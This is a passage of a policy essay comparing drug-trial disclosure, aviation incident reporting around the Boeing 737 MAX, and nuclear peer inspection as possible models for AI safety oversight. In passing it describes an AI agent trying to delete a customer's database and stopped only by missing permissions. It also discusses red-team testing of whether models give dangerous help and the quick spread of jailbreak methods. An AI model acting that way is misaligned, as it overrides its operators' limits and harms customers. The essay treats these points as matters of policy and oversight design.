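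Turner and colleagues think new rules probably caused much of the improvement. Leading medical journals announced in 2004 that they would publish only trials that researchers had registered publicly in advance, which makes it harder for a trial to go unreported. But antidepressants had also attracted lawsuits and bad publicity, so reporting might have improved anyway. The comparison covers only whether the drugs worked. In the older trials, reports of serious side effects were also often incomplete, and it isn't known whether they have improved.

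### A duty to publish without fines

Companies sometimes hid evidence that their drugs were harmful, as well as evidence that they didn't work. *Beyond Trial Registration* (Sim and Detmer, 2005) reports that GlaxoSmithKline paid $2.5 million in 2004 to settle a lawsuit over the suppression of trial results showing that its antidepressant Paxil increased suicidal thoughts in children. That is very little money for a large drug company.

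In 2007 Congress required the sponsors of many trials, meaning the companies, universities or agencies responsible for them, to post their results on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov. Results are normally due one year after the last patient is measured for the trial's main outcome. Detailed rules did not take effect until 2017, and the first results under them were due in January 2018. The FDA can fine a sponsor daily for each trial with overdue results. The Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science's *About the FDAAA Compliance Tracker* uses a rate of $11,569 a day, at which a trial one year overdue could cost its sponsor about $4.2 million.

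DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked all 4,209 trials whose results were due by September 2019. Sponsors had posted results for 64% of the trials, and for 41% on time. Companies did better than universities, and trials sponsored by the American government did worst, at 31% on time. Hiding bad news is therefore only part of the explanation, since a university has no share price to protect and may have nobody assigned to post results. However, once a trial was overdue, companies were more likely than other sponsors to leave it unreported.

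DeVito and colleagues estimated that the FDA could have collected more than $4 billion in fines by then, but they found no record that it had imposed any. When a campaign group later petitioned for fines, the FDA refused, citing its discretion, but agreed to publish its preliminary warnings, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*.

In March 2026 the FDA reminded more than 2,200 companies and researchers to report missing trial results. It said that 29.6% of the trials that very probably fall under the law had no results on the website (FDA, 2026). An independent tracker's figure was 21.5%, according to TranspariMED's *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities over missing clinical trial* (2026). The figures differ because the law is badly written and the FDA has to check each trial's files to learn whether it applies. TranspariMED, which campaigns for trial reporting,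 counted eight formal warning letters and no fines. The FDA sent two more letters in October, according to Russo's *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (2026).

The missing share was 36% in 2019, so reporting has probably improved without fines, although sponsors of some older trials have also had more time to report. Sponsors still obey the two rules very differently. Companies give the FDA all their phase 2 and phase 3 results because they want its approval, but sponsors often fail to give the public the same kind of information because they have so far not been fined for withholding it.

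### Vioxx

The FDA approved Merck's painkiller Vioxx in May 1999, after trials that were too small and too short to reveal much about heart attacks. Merck had also started a trial, VIGOR, to show that Vioxx was gentler on the stomach than an older painkiller, naproxen. About 8,000 patients with rheumatoid arthritis took one drug or the other, typically for nine months. By March 2000 Merck knew that patients on Vioxx had suffered about half as many serious stomach problems as those on naproxen, but several times as many heart attacks.

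VIGOR had no placebo group, so it couldn't show whether Vioxx harmed the heart or naproxen protected it. Merck favoured the second explanation. The *New England Journal of Medicine* published the results in November 2000, in an article that reported heart attacks as less common with naproxen (0.1%) than with Vioxx (0.4%). It could equally have reported them as about four times as common with Vioxx. The article also left out three heart attacks in the Vioxx group because they happened after the cut-off date for counting heart problems, which was earlier than the one for stomach problems. The journal's editors publicly criticised the omission in December 2005.

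The FDA had fuller data than the journal's readers, yet the drug's label did not describe the VIGOR heart findings until April 2002. The clearest evidence of the heart risk came from a trial designed to test whether Vioxx prevented growths in the colon. It followed about 2,600 patients for up to three years. Patients on Vioxx had about twice as many heart attacks and strokes as those on the placebo, and the difference emerged after about 18 months. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004. A year later, Sim and Detmer noted that critics had accused Merck and Pfizer of withholding results that showed the heart risks of this class of drugs.

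Merck's shares fell by about 27% on the day it withdrew Vioxx, a loss of more than $25 billion. In 2007 Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion, roughly two years of Vioxx sales, to settle most of the American lawsuits. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues estimated in 2005 that the drug had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. The settlement came to between $35,000 and $55,000 per case, which is surely much less than the harm. The fall in the share price was a far larger penalty, although much of it reflected lost Vioxx sales.

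Merck had to test its drug to get it approved, but the required trials could not answer the question that turned out to matter most. That took a long trial against a placebo, and by 2000 Merck was already selling the drug, so such a trial could only hurt sales.

### Studies promised for later

The FDA often approves a drug on condition that the company studies it further. This brings useful medicines to patients sooner, but it weakens the company's reason to finish the work. Suppose a drug earns $100 million a year and a required safety study has a 10% chance of ending its sales. Each year of delay is then worth an average of $10 million to the company, plus whatever it saves by not running the study. Patients also have less reason to join a trial in which they might get a placebo when their doctor can prescribe the drug. Reports of side effects from ordinary use are a poor substitute for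 a trial because they have no comparison group to show how many patients would have fallen ill anyway.

Tavneos, a treatment for rare autoimmune diseases, is a recent example. Hilzenrath (2026), in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years*, reports that FDA experts argued against approving it, partly because the safety data were limited. The agency approved it in 2021 and required a safety study of 300 patients. By autumn 2025 the company had enrolled 21. Liver damage was one of the risks the study was meant to examine, and by then the FDA had identified dozens of cases that the drug had possibly or probably caused. In April 2026 the agency proposed to withdraw its approval.

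It's hard to tell how typical this is. Hilzenrath found hundreds of studies behind schedule in FDA data, but RAPS's *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results* describes research published in July 2026 which found that companies had completed the required or promised studies for nearly nine in ten of the drugs that had them. Both can be true, because a study can finish years late and still count as complete. The delay matters a great deal to patients who take the drug in the meantime.

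These later studies matter more as drugs are approved on less evidence. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, catalogued 6,763 studies linked to new drugs approved from 2016 to 2024, and found that from 2017 approvals were most often based on a single study. In 2024, more than two-thirds of newly approved drugs relied on one study, according to KFF Health News' *Many New Drugs Were Approved After Just One Study, Analysis Finds* (2026). One large, well-run trial can be more convincing than two weak ones, but if its result is a fluke, there is no second trial to show that.

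### How far AI differs

AI developers face no comparable condition on sales in the United States, where the new state laws on frontier AI rely mainly on disclosure. Brundage and colleagues say that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains.

*Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies* estimates that safety and quality work accounts for 50% to 90% of the cost of developing a drug. In its breakdown of a $1 billion drug, clinical trials cost $335 million, failed candidates $330 million, and laboratory and animal work $225 million. Many of these trials also test whether the drug works, so the share for safety alone must be smaller. There seems to be no reliable public figure for AI. Even if developers published one, it would be hard to interpret. Training a frontier model costs far more than making a first batch of pills,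 so an AI developer could test as thoroughly as a drug maker and still spend a much smaller share of its budget on testing.

The lack of an agreed endpoint in AI testing is a more serious difference. An endpoint is the result a trial is designed to measure, such as the change in a patient's depression score after eight weeks. Drug makers and the FDA can agree on it before the trial and then see whether the drug beat the placebo. There is no such standard for judging whether a model is too helpful to a would-be attacker. The developer usually chooses the task, the tools, the number of attempts and the score that counts as dangerous, and it can change them between models.

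The essay proposes using the statistics of drug trials. If testers make n independent attempts to get dangerous help from a model and all of them fail, they can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 3/n. To show that fewer than one team in 1,000 would succeed, they would need about 3,000 teams. At $1 million per team, the budget of a fairly serious attacker, the test would cost $3 billion, about 100 times as much as a large drug trial. AI agents could make many of the attempts more cheaply. The larger problem is that attackers learn from one another. Unlike a drug's side effects, a method of getting past a model's safeguards can spread to thousands of people in a day, so a low success rate is less reassuring than it would be for a drug.

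Drug trials also look for harm to the patient who takes the drug. They aren't designed to find out whether somebody could use the drug to harm other people, and that kind of misuse is one of the main concerns about frontier models.

Finally, a pill stays the same after approval, and a company that changes its formula may need new studies. AI developers keep adjusting their models and the software around them, and users find new uses for them. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding may become misleading within days or weeks. Monitoring after release therefore matters more for AI than for drugs, but it is often missing. *The Watchtower Imperative* cites a finding that only 9% of the AI health tools registered with the FDA had a plan for such monitoring.

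### The cost of waiting

Premarket approval also does harm, because patients suffer or die while they wait for a drug that works. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 law had more than halved the number of new drugs without making them better on average. A regulator has reason to be too cautious, since the public will blame it for approving a dangerous drug but will rarely notice the people who died because an approval came late. In *Blocking Breakthroughs* (2026), the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, which campaigns against regulation, complains that the FDA has turned companies down for using historical data, for relying on trials in a single region and for minor manufacturing problems. Its five case studies can show that some refusals were questionable, but not how often the FDA refuses a drug that patients should have had.

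Whether the wait is worthwhile depends on how likely the product is to be harmful. Suppose a drug would save 1,000 lives a year if it is good and kill 3,000 people a year if it is bad, and a perfect test takes one year. If the chance that it is bad is 20%, selling it untested saves an average of 200 lives a year, while selling it only if it passes the test saves an average of 800 a year once the test is over. Waiting for the test loses 200 lives, but avoiding the risk of selling a bad drug makes up for that in four months. If the chance is only 2%, waiting loses 920 lives, and making up for that takes about 15 years. Without the test, doctors might eventually notice the harm, but this can be slow, as with Vioxx, which stayed on sale for more than five years.

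The same calculation is less favourable to long tests of AI, because developers often replace a model within months. A year of testing could take longer than the model stays on sale, though much of what the testers learned would carry over to the next one. A shorter test would avoid most of this loss. The calculation also omits an advantage of requiring approval. Every developer would have to wait before selling, so a careful company would no longer lose a month of sales to a rival that skipped the test.

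## Aviation: protected error reporting and the Boeing 737 MAX

As with medicines, a manufacturer can't sell a new airliner in the United States until a regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), has approved its design. Aviation also depends on protected reporting, which spares people and companies some of the penalties for errors they report themselves. People who want AI companies to share more about their failures often point to protected reporting as a model. The same industry produced the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these planes crashed within five months, killing 346 people, after Boeing employees had seen signs of trouble with the plane's software.

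### Why pilots report their own mistakes

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

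The FAA started a reporting programme in 1975, and NASA began running it in April 1976 as the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA does research on aviation but can't fine a pilot or suspend a licence. Two analysts read each report within five working days, and one may telephone the person who sent it. They then remove all identifying details, return the strip of the form with the sender's name, and eventually destroy the original. If a report describes a hazard, NASA sends an anonymous warning to whoever can fix it. After one such warning in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X that pilots could miss in bad weather.

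A federal regulation, reproduced in Angle of Attack's *FAR DECODED*, bars the FAA from using these reports in enforcement, except for information about accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns about a mistake in another way, such as from radar, the pilot can show the returned strip as proof of having reported it. The FAA will then not impose a fine or suspension, although it may still record a violation. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, this waiver applies only if the violation was inadvertent, involved no crime, accident or lack of competence, and was the pilot's first in five years. The pilot must also have sent the report within 10 days.

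Suppose a pilot strays from an assigned altitude, the FAA has a 5% chance of noticing, and a suspension would cost the pilot $20,000. A pilot who says nothing would lose $1,000 on average, while one who confesses to the FAA without protection would lose $20,000. A report to NASA takes perhaps an hour and removes the risk of suspension, so even a pilot who doesn't care about other people's safety has a reason to send one. The waiver gives pilots little reason to be careless, because it doesn't cover deliberate violations and can't protect anyone from a crash.

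NASA received about 400 reports a month at first and 106,087 in all of 2023. It now generally receives more than 10,000 a month. It has received more than 2.3 million in total and has issued over 8,150 warnings based on them, or about one for every 280 reports. In February 2026, airline and air-taxi pilots sent just over half of the reports, and mechanics sent 3%.

### Reports from airlines and manufacturers

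Many airlines also run an Aviation Safety Action Program, in which employees report to a committee drawn from the airline, the FAA and usually a union. The committee decides whether to accept a report and what the airline should correct. The FAA (2022) reported that 62 airlines (66%) had such a programme in 2022. In 2023 the FAA stopped opening enforcement files on accepted reports that might involve a violation, according to the aviation news service AIN (2023).

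Companies can report their own violations too. Under the FAA's *Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2024), a company must tell the FAA within 24 hours of detecting an apparent violation, and generally before the FAA learns of it from anyone else. The violation must not be reckless, intentional or a sign that the company is unfit to operate. The company must also stop the violation immediately, and agree on a lasting fix and a later check that the fix worked. If the FAA accepts the report, it takes no action against the company and keeps the report from the public. If it rejects the report, it can use the contents as evidence, so a company that is unsure whether it qualifies takes a risk by reporting. The FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2016) describes a separate version for manufacturers.

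Reports help little unless someone acts on them, so American airlines have had to run a safety management system since 2018. This is a set of procedures for finding hazards, judging how serious they are, reducing them and checking that the changes work. The FAA's *Safety Management Systems* (2024) extended the requirement to charter and air-tour operators and the main aircraft manufacturers, and required confidential channels for employees' reports. Existing manufacturers have until May 2027 to comply. In one of the FAA's examples, an airline's pilots notice small, repeated problems with the flight controls. The airline tells the manufacturer, which traces the problems to a badly calibrated tool and warns every operator whose aircraft it may have affected.

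### Evidence that reporting prevents accidents

Flying became much safer over the decades in which reporting spread, but aircraft, training and navigation improved too. NASA calls the number of accidents that its reporting system has prevented "unknowable". The evidence for safety management systems is also thin. The FAA expected the 2024 rule to cost $47.4 million a year and did not quantify the benefits. It judged that such systems could have mitigated 35 of the 215 accidents that charter and commuter operators had from 2015 to 2019, but described the evidence from companies that had adopted them voluntarily as anecdotal.

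*Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) examined whether airlines learn from near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. Using data from 1990 to 2007, the researchers found that airlines became safer after their own and other airlines' accidents, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious. Airlines did not improve after near misses that gave no clear warning of serious danger. A reporting system collects many such events, which are the ones people most easily dismiss.

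A collision near Washington in January 2025 shows how a regulator can miss a pattern in its own data. An army helicopter hit an airliner landing at Reagan National airport, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. Homendy, who chairs the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the agency that investigates accidents, gives its findings in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (2026). From January 2018 to February 2025, aeroplanes and helicopters on two nearby routes had come within 1,000 feet of each other 4,067 times and within 500 feet 348 times. FAA rules required a yearly review of helicopter routes, but the FAA could not document that anyone had done one for the Washington area.

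The FAA had also failed to act when local controllers raised concerns about known conflict areas, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026). An investigator quoted in the Washington Examiner's *NTSB* article on the hearing said that the FAA had mostly examined close encounters one at a time, to see whether someone had broken a rule. She also said that staff feared retaliation and that managers often discouraged reporting because it made the facility look bad. The FAA both regulates aviation and runs air traffic control, so its managers had the same reason to avoid bad news as managers at a company.

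This weakness was known by 2009, when the Transportation Department's inspector general called the FAA's handling of reports from airline staff "a missed opportunity" and asked for a central database to look for trends (AIN 2009). Protected reporting brings in information that would otherwise stay hidden, but whether it prevents accidents depends on how the people who receive the reports act on them.

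### What Boeing knew about the 737 MAX

In 2011 Boeing was losing orders to a new, more fuel-efficient version of the Airbus A320. It responded by putting larger engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s, instead of developing a new aircraft. The engines sat higher and further forward than the old ones, and in some manoeuvres they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added software, known as MCAS, that moved the tail to push the nose down.

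The first version of the software worked only at high speed and needed signals from two kinds of sensor. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail about four times as far. The new version relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, the software could push the nose down repeatedly while the aircraft was climbing normally.

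Boeing wanted pilots who already flew the 737 to need only a short computer course for the MAX, because simulator time is expensive for airlines. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. In 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX, Mark Forkner, asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the agency agreed. Some FAA flight-test staff knew that MCAS had become more powerful, but the group that decided what training pilots needed did not.

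The US House transportation committee collected much of the evidence about Boeing's own tests and published it in 2020. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing still assumed that airline pilots would respond within four seconds. In 2015 a Boeing engineer asked in an email whether the aircraft was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In November 2016 Forkner told a colleague that MCAS was "running rampant" in the simulator and that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)", but he did not go on to correct what he had told the FAA.

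In August 2017, after deliveries had begun, Boeing also learned that a warning light meant to show when the two angle sensors disagreed did not work on most of the fleet. It planned to fix this in 2020 and did not tell the FAA or the airlines until after the first crash.

These findings came from Boeing's internal testing, but no one person seems to have put them together. Different people in a very large company knew about the simulator result, the engineer's question and the promise to Southwest. So Boeing did look for problems, at least some of the time, but it failed later, when deciding whether to act on what it found and whether to tell anyone.

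### Checkers on Boeing's payroll

The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of an airliner, so it authorises some of a manufacturer's employees to do part of the work on its behalf, a practice called delegated certification. An FAA office of about 45 people supervised the roughly 1,500 Boeing employees who had this authority. As the MAX programme went on, the FAA handed over more of the work, until Boeing's employees were responsible for about nine-tenths of the certification plans.

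Delegation has advantages. A company's engineers know its aircraft far better than a visiting inspector does, and airliners certified this way have had an excellent safety record. But the employees who represented the FAA were paid by Boeing and reported to Boeing managers. Before 2009, the FAA appointed most such engineers itself and dealt with them directly. Under the later system, Boeing selected them, and the FAA dealt with them through Boeing managers.

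Boeing surveyed these employees in 2016. Among those who replied, 39% said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen to them if they reported it. Boeing therefore knew its checkers were under pressure two years before the first crash, although the survey doesn't show that any of them approved something unsafe. The public learned of the result only because Congress obtained it.

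Boeing could already use the voluntary disclosure programme for manufacturers when Forkner sent his messages in November 2016. But the programme offers only relief from penalties, which doesn't make up for the commercial losses Boeing kept quiet to avoid. If the FAA had learned how powerful the software had become, it might have required simulator training. Boeing would then have owed Southwest its discount and lost one of its main arguments for choosing the MAX over an Airbus.

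### What the crashes cost

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing 189 people. A faulty angle sensor had set off MCAS, and the pilots did not know the software existed. Boeing and the FAA reminded airlines of an existing emergency procedure while Boeing worked on a repair. An internal FAA analysis that December estimated that without a repair, the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but the agency let the aircraft keep flying. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in much the same way, killing 157 people. Regulators around the world then grounded the aircraft, and the US grounding lasted 20 months.

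Boeing's shares fell by about 7% on the day of the first crash but reached a record high four months later. In the two trading days after the second crash they fell by 11%, or more than $25 billion, similar to what McDonnell Douglas lost after the DC-10 crash of 1979. Investors apparently treated one crash as bad luck, or as the airline's fault, and reacted strongly only when a second crash suggested a problem with the aircraft.

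In January 2020 Boeing estimated the cost of the grounding at $18.6 billion, of which $8.3 billion was for airlines that had lost the use of their aircraft. American government agencies typically value a life saved at around $12 million, which puts the loss from the deaths at about $4 billion. Boeing therefore probably paid for most of the harm, a far larger share than an AI developer could expect to pay for most misuse of its models.

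Criminal law added less. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA. Of this, $1.77 billion went to airlines and $500 million to the victims' families, while the criminal fine was only $244 million. In 2024 prosecutors decided that Boeing had broken the agreement, and in July it agreed to plead guilty. The Center for AI Policy's *What Boeing's Negligence Reveals About Corporate Incentives* (2024) drew a lesson from the plea about AI companies racing to release products. But a judge rejected the plea deal in December 2024, and in 2025 the Justice Department negotiated a settlement of about $1.1 billion without a conviction. A judge granted the department's request to dismiss the case in November 2025 despite disagreeing with the request, as Wicho (2025) reported in *Boeing se libra, probablemente para siempre, del juicio*.

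Families have had more success in civil court. A jury awarded $29 million to the relatives of one United Nations engineer, according to Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*. Individuals have faced few legal or financial penalties. A jury acquitted Forkner of fraud in 2022, and Boeing's chief executive lost his job but left with about $62 million in shares and pension benefits. Directors settled a shareholder lawsuit over the crashes for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid.

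### Why such a large loss did not make Boeing careful

Suppose that telling the FAA everything about MCAS would have cost Boeing $400 million in discounts and lost sales. Boeing eventually lost $18.6 billion, so staying silent made financial sense only if the chance of a disaster was below about 2%. Anyone at Boeing who knew about the single sensor, the pilot's slow response and the stronger software would have had good reason to think the chance was higher. But no manager had to estimate that chance, while the discount was a fixed sum in a contract. Employees who held up the schedule would also have had to answer for the delay immediately.

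The 737 MAX case is a problem for the argument that AI developers will test carefully because a catastrophe would ruin them. Boeing had valuable customers and a famous name to lose, and it could not have hidden its aircraft's failures. Its liability gave shareholders a reason to want safety, but only weakly influenced the people making decisions.

Kierans and colleagues are more hopeful, arguing that strict rules on documentation and outside validation have made innovation in aviation software easier because companies know what they must do to limit their liability. That is plausible for routine software. But the MAX went through the same system, and its documentation did not protect people once those deciding on pilot training were relying on an outdated description.

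### The missing bolts

On 5 January 2024 a panel filling an unused exit blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. The NTSB found that workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel to repair rivets and refitted it without the four bolts that held it in place. Boeing had no record of the removal, so no inspector knew to check the panel.

In February 2024, an expert panel set up by Congress described a gap between how Boeing's senior managers and its other employees saw the company's safety culture. Boeing already had a voluntary safety management system, as DT Next noted when the FAA made such systems compulsory that April, but these systems can't assess hazards that nobody enters into them.

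In 2020 Congress tried to protect the company employees who check aircraft for the FAA. It gave the agency a say in choosing them and made it illegal for a company to interfere with their work. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million, a small fraction of the price of one aircraft, for several violations. In one, a Boeing employee pressed a checker to approve a 737 MAX so that Boeing could deliver it on schedule, even though the checker had found that it did not meet the standards. The checker did at least refuse at first, and the FAA found out about the pressure.

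Shareholders have had little success in court over the panel. A Delaware court dismissed a suit that sought to hold directors and officers responsible, according to Law360's *Boeing Beats Suit Over Board's 737 Max Safety Oversight*. Reuters' *US appeals court decertifies Boeing class action stemming from MAX 9 blowout* (2026) reports that investors who accused Boeing of overstating its commitment to safety also lost the right to sue as a class. In more than a dozen suits by passengers, the parties were still exchanging evidence when Law360's *Boeing 737 Max Door Plug Suits Get Special Discovery Judge* appeared.

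### What would count as a near miss in AI

In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2026) studied reporting in nine American industries to see what might work for AI. They distinguish between flaws in a system, near misses, and events that cause harm. A phrase that gets past a model's safeguards is a flaw. If an AI agent tries to delete a customer's database and fails only because its account lacks permission, that is a near miss. Most of what internal safety evaluation finds would count as flaws, although a test can itself go wrong, as happened at OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026.

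Near misses are worth collecting because they are far more common than accidents. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. For AI, the number could be overwhelming. If a developer's models handle a billion conversations a day and safeguards fail in one in a million, they fail 365,000 times a year, more than three times the number of reports NASA received in 2023. A pilot's report is often the only account of what happened in a cockpit, but an AI developer usually has logs. The developer could report patterns and file individual reports only for unusual or serious events, provided that somebody searches the logs.

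NASA's role suggests that reports should go to a body that cannot punish. Wei and Heim note that people trust such a body more, and that regulators may avoid asking for reports that could make the regulators themselves look bad. They add that one system can rarely serve both learning and punishment. A voluntary system would therefore have to exist alongside mandatory reporting of the most serious incidents, which California and the European Union have adopted.

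*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers report near misses, test results and evidence of dangerous abilities to government, independent experts and one another. Only developers that contribute would receive the others' reports, and commercially sensitive details of how a company builds its models would go only to government. This gives developers a reason to join, but the value of joining depends on how honestly the others report. A company could report minor faults, withhold a serious one, and still learn from its rivals.

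Protecting pilots from licence suspension works, but the same protection would do little for AI researchers, who have no licence for a regulator to suspend. They have more reason to fear losing their jobs or their shares in the company, or being sued for breaking a confidentiality agreement, and only protection against their employer would help with that. Wei and Heim add that airlines run their staff reporting programmes with unions, which barely exist in the AI industry.

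The most valuable protection for companies would probably be a rule that keeps their reports out of court. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if lawyers could not obtain the reports. But victims may need the same information to prove their case, and if they can't get it, the company's liability share falls. A law could protect the report but keep the underlying logs available to courts, much as the FAA can still use its own radar records when a pilot has reported to NASA.

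Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model will transfer easily. NASA runs a similar system for American railways, but only 23 of about 800 companies had joined by 2022. AI developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details. Close cooperation with a regulator could also give the companies too much influence over it. Protected reporting seems most likely to work for accidents and oversights that wouldn't delay a launch. A developer that finds a problem serious enough to delay a major release is in the position Boeing was in during 2016, because it would lose far more from the delay than from any penalty a regulator could waive.

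## Nuclear operators inspecting one another

Reactor operators in the United States share reports of their failures, and they also inspect one another's plants through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). They founded INPO in December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. INPO can't fine a company or close a plant, but Rees (1994) argues in *Hostages of Each Other* that it transformed the way the industry ran its reactors. As the title suggests, operators accepted inspection because each company's future depended on how well the others behaved.

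### Why operators cared about one another's plants

The Three Mile Island accident began when a relief valve stuck open and let out cooling water. The operators misread their instruments, thought the reactor held too much water and cut back the emergency supply. About half of the core melted, but very little radiation escaped. Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had made the same mistake. Their reactor was running at low power, and they noticed the mistake in time. Engineers at the manufacturer wanted to warn its other customers, but no warning reached Three Mile Island.

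The accident nearly bankrupted the plant's owner and harmed companies that had done nothing wrong. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shut other reactors of the same make until their owners had made changes. It also stopped issuing operating licences for most of a year and ordered expensive alterations at every plant. Operators feared that a second accident would destroy the industry. The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* attributes their support for INPO to the recognition that any one company's actions affect all the others.

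A hypothetical example shows why the companies needed a joint body. Suppose an accident would cost the plant's owner $2 billion and each of 50 other companies $100 million, and a $3 million inspection lowers the chance of an accident by one in 1,000. On average, the inspection saves the owner $2 million, which is less than it costs, and saves each of the other companies only $100,000. Together, the 51 companies save $7 million, so a body they all fund can carry out inspections that no single company would pay for.

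### Inspections, grades and insurance

INPO sends around 20 people to a plant for about two weeks, including engineers and managers on loan from other operators. They watch the control room and the maintenance crews, interview staff and compare what they see with INPO's objectives. According to GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a review by Congress's auditors, INPO evaluated each plant about once every 17 months and expected more than the NRC's legal minimum. INPO let each company decide how to meet the objectives. Today it also monitors plant data between visits, and operators can compare their reactors with the rest of the industry, according to its strategy chief in ANS's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026).

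INPO gives each plant an overall grade from 1, the best, to 5. Chief executives learn how every plant did at a closed meeting, and Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reports that attendance is mandatory. Michael Morris, who then ran a company with dozens of power stations, told the journal that he always knew what was going on at his nuclear plant and knew less about one of his coal plants. INPO gives bad news to chief executives, who can overrule the schedule, in front of peers whose respect they want. At Boeing, by contrast, the warnings about the 737 MAX stayed with test pilots and engineers.

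Grades also affect insurance. The operators own a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers damage to their plants. It requires INPO membership and considers the grades when setting premiums. The commentator Devanney thinks an American plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

Peer pressure has sometimes failed until the regulator stepped in. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent the company's directors a scathing letter, and the company's two top executives soon left. Rees treats the NRC's power to close plants as part of why INPO works, since a company that ignores its peers may then face the regulator.

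### Paying for one another's accidents

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 governs compensation for people outside a plant. Each large plant must carry $500 million of liability insurance. If the damages exceed that, the owners of all the country's large reactors share the next part of the bill, up to about $166 million per reactor, in yearly instalments of at most about $25 million. NRC's *Part 140—Financial Protection Requirements and Indemnity Agreements* requires them to guarantee that they can pay. With about 95 reactors, the insurance and the shared payments come to roughly $16 billion. A company with ten reactors could owe about $1.66 billion for an accident at another company's plant.

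The Act also caps liability at that total, after which Congress decides whether victims get more. If an accident did $80 billion of harm, the whole industry would pay about a fifth. The Act gives operators a reason to watch one another, but it protects them from the full cost of the worst accidents, much as bankruptcy would protect an AI developer.

Devanney calls this arrangement a "suicide pact" and credits it with the creation of INPO, but the sums involved make that doubtful. In 1979 the shared payment was at most $5 million per reactor, and the claims from Three Mile Island, about $71 million, were too small to trigger it. Congress did not raise the maximum to $63 million until 1988. When INPO was created, operators had far more to fear from closures and new regulations than from paying one another's claims.

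### What secrecy costs the public

INPO keeps its grades and reports confidential so that plant staff will speak openly and companies will accept harsh criticism. GAO found that NRC inspectors stationed at plants had to read INPO's evaluations but were not supposed to take copies or base enforcement on them. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold INPO reports from a campaign group that had requested them under the Freedom of Information Act.

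GAO also found that in about 12 cases over two years, the NRC had decided not to publish a safety notice because INPO had already alerted the industry. One notice would have described valves that three plants had set wrongly over five years. People living near the plants may not have learned about the fault, although operators did. GAO recommended that the NRC publish such notices anyway. The public lost only some information, because operators must report many events to the NRC, which makes those reports public.

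The public can't see the grades, so someone who lives near a plant with a grade of 4 can't use it to press for a better manager, and a researcher can't check whether bad grades predict accidents. American reactors improved a great deal after 1980. They produced under 60% of their maximum possible output that year and about 90% by the early 2000s, with far fewer emergency shutdowns. But the NRC's rules, operator training and plant management also changed in that period, and without public grades it's hard to say how much of the improvement is due to INPO.

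### Reactors that had to earn their keep

Regulated utilities could usually pass the costs of a reactor on to their customers. From the late 1990s, as several states opened their electricity markets, utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to companies that earned only the market price of the power. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes in unplanned shutdowns, fires, workers' radiation doses and serious enforcement actions at these reactors with those at other reactors. Safety at the sold reactors got no worse and improved on some measures, although critics had expected the new owners to neglect it. The sold reactors also produced more power.

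This is evidence against the view that a stronger profit motive erodes safety. The likely reason is that many dangerous events also stop a reactor from earning money. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells power at $50 per megawatt-hour earns $1.2 million a day, so a month's unplanned shutdown costs $36 million in sales. NEI, the industry's lobby, makes a similar argument in *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020). However, every reactor in Hausman's study belonged to INPO and answered to the NRC before and after its sale, so the study can't show how profit-seeking owners would behave without either organization.

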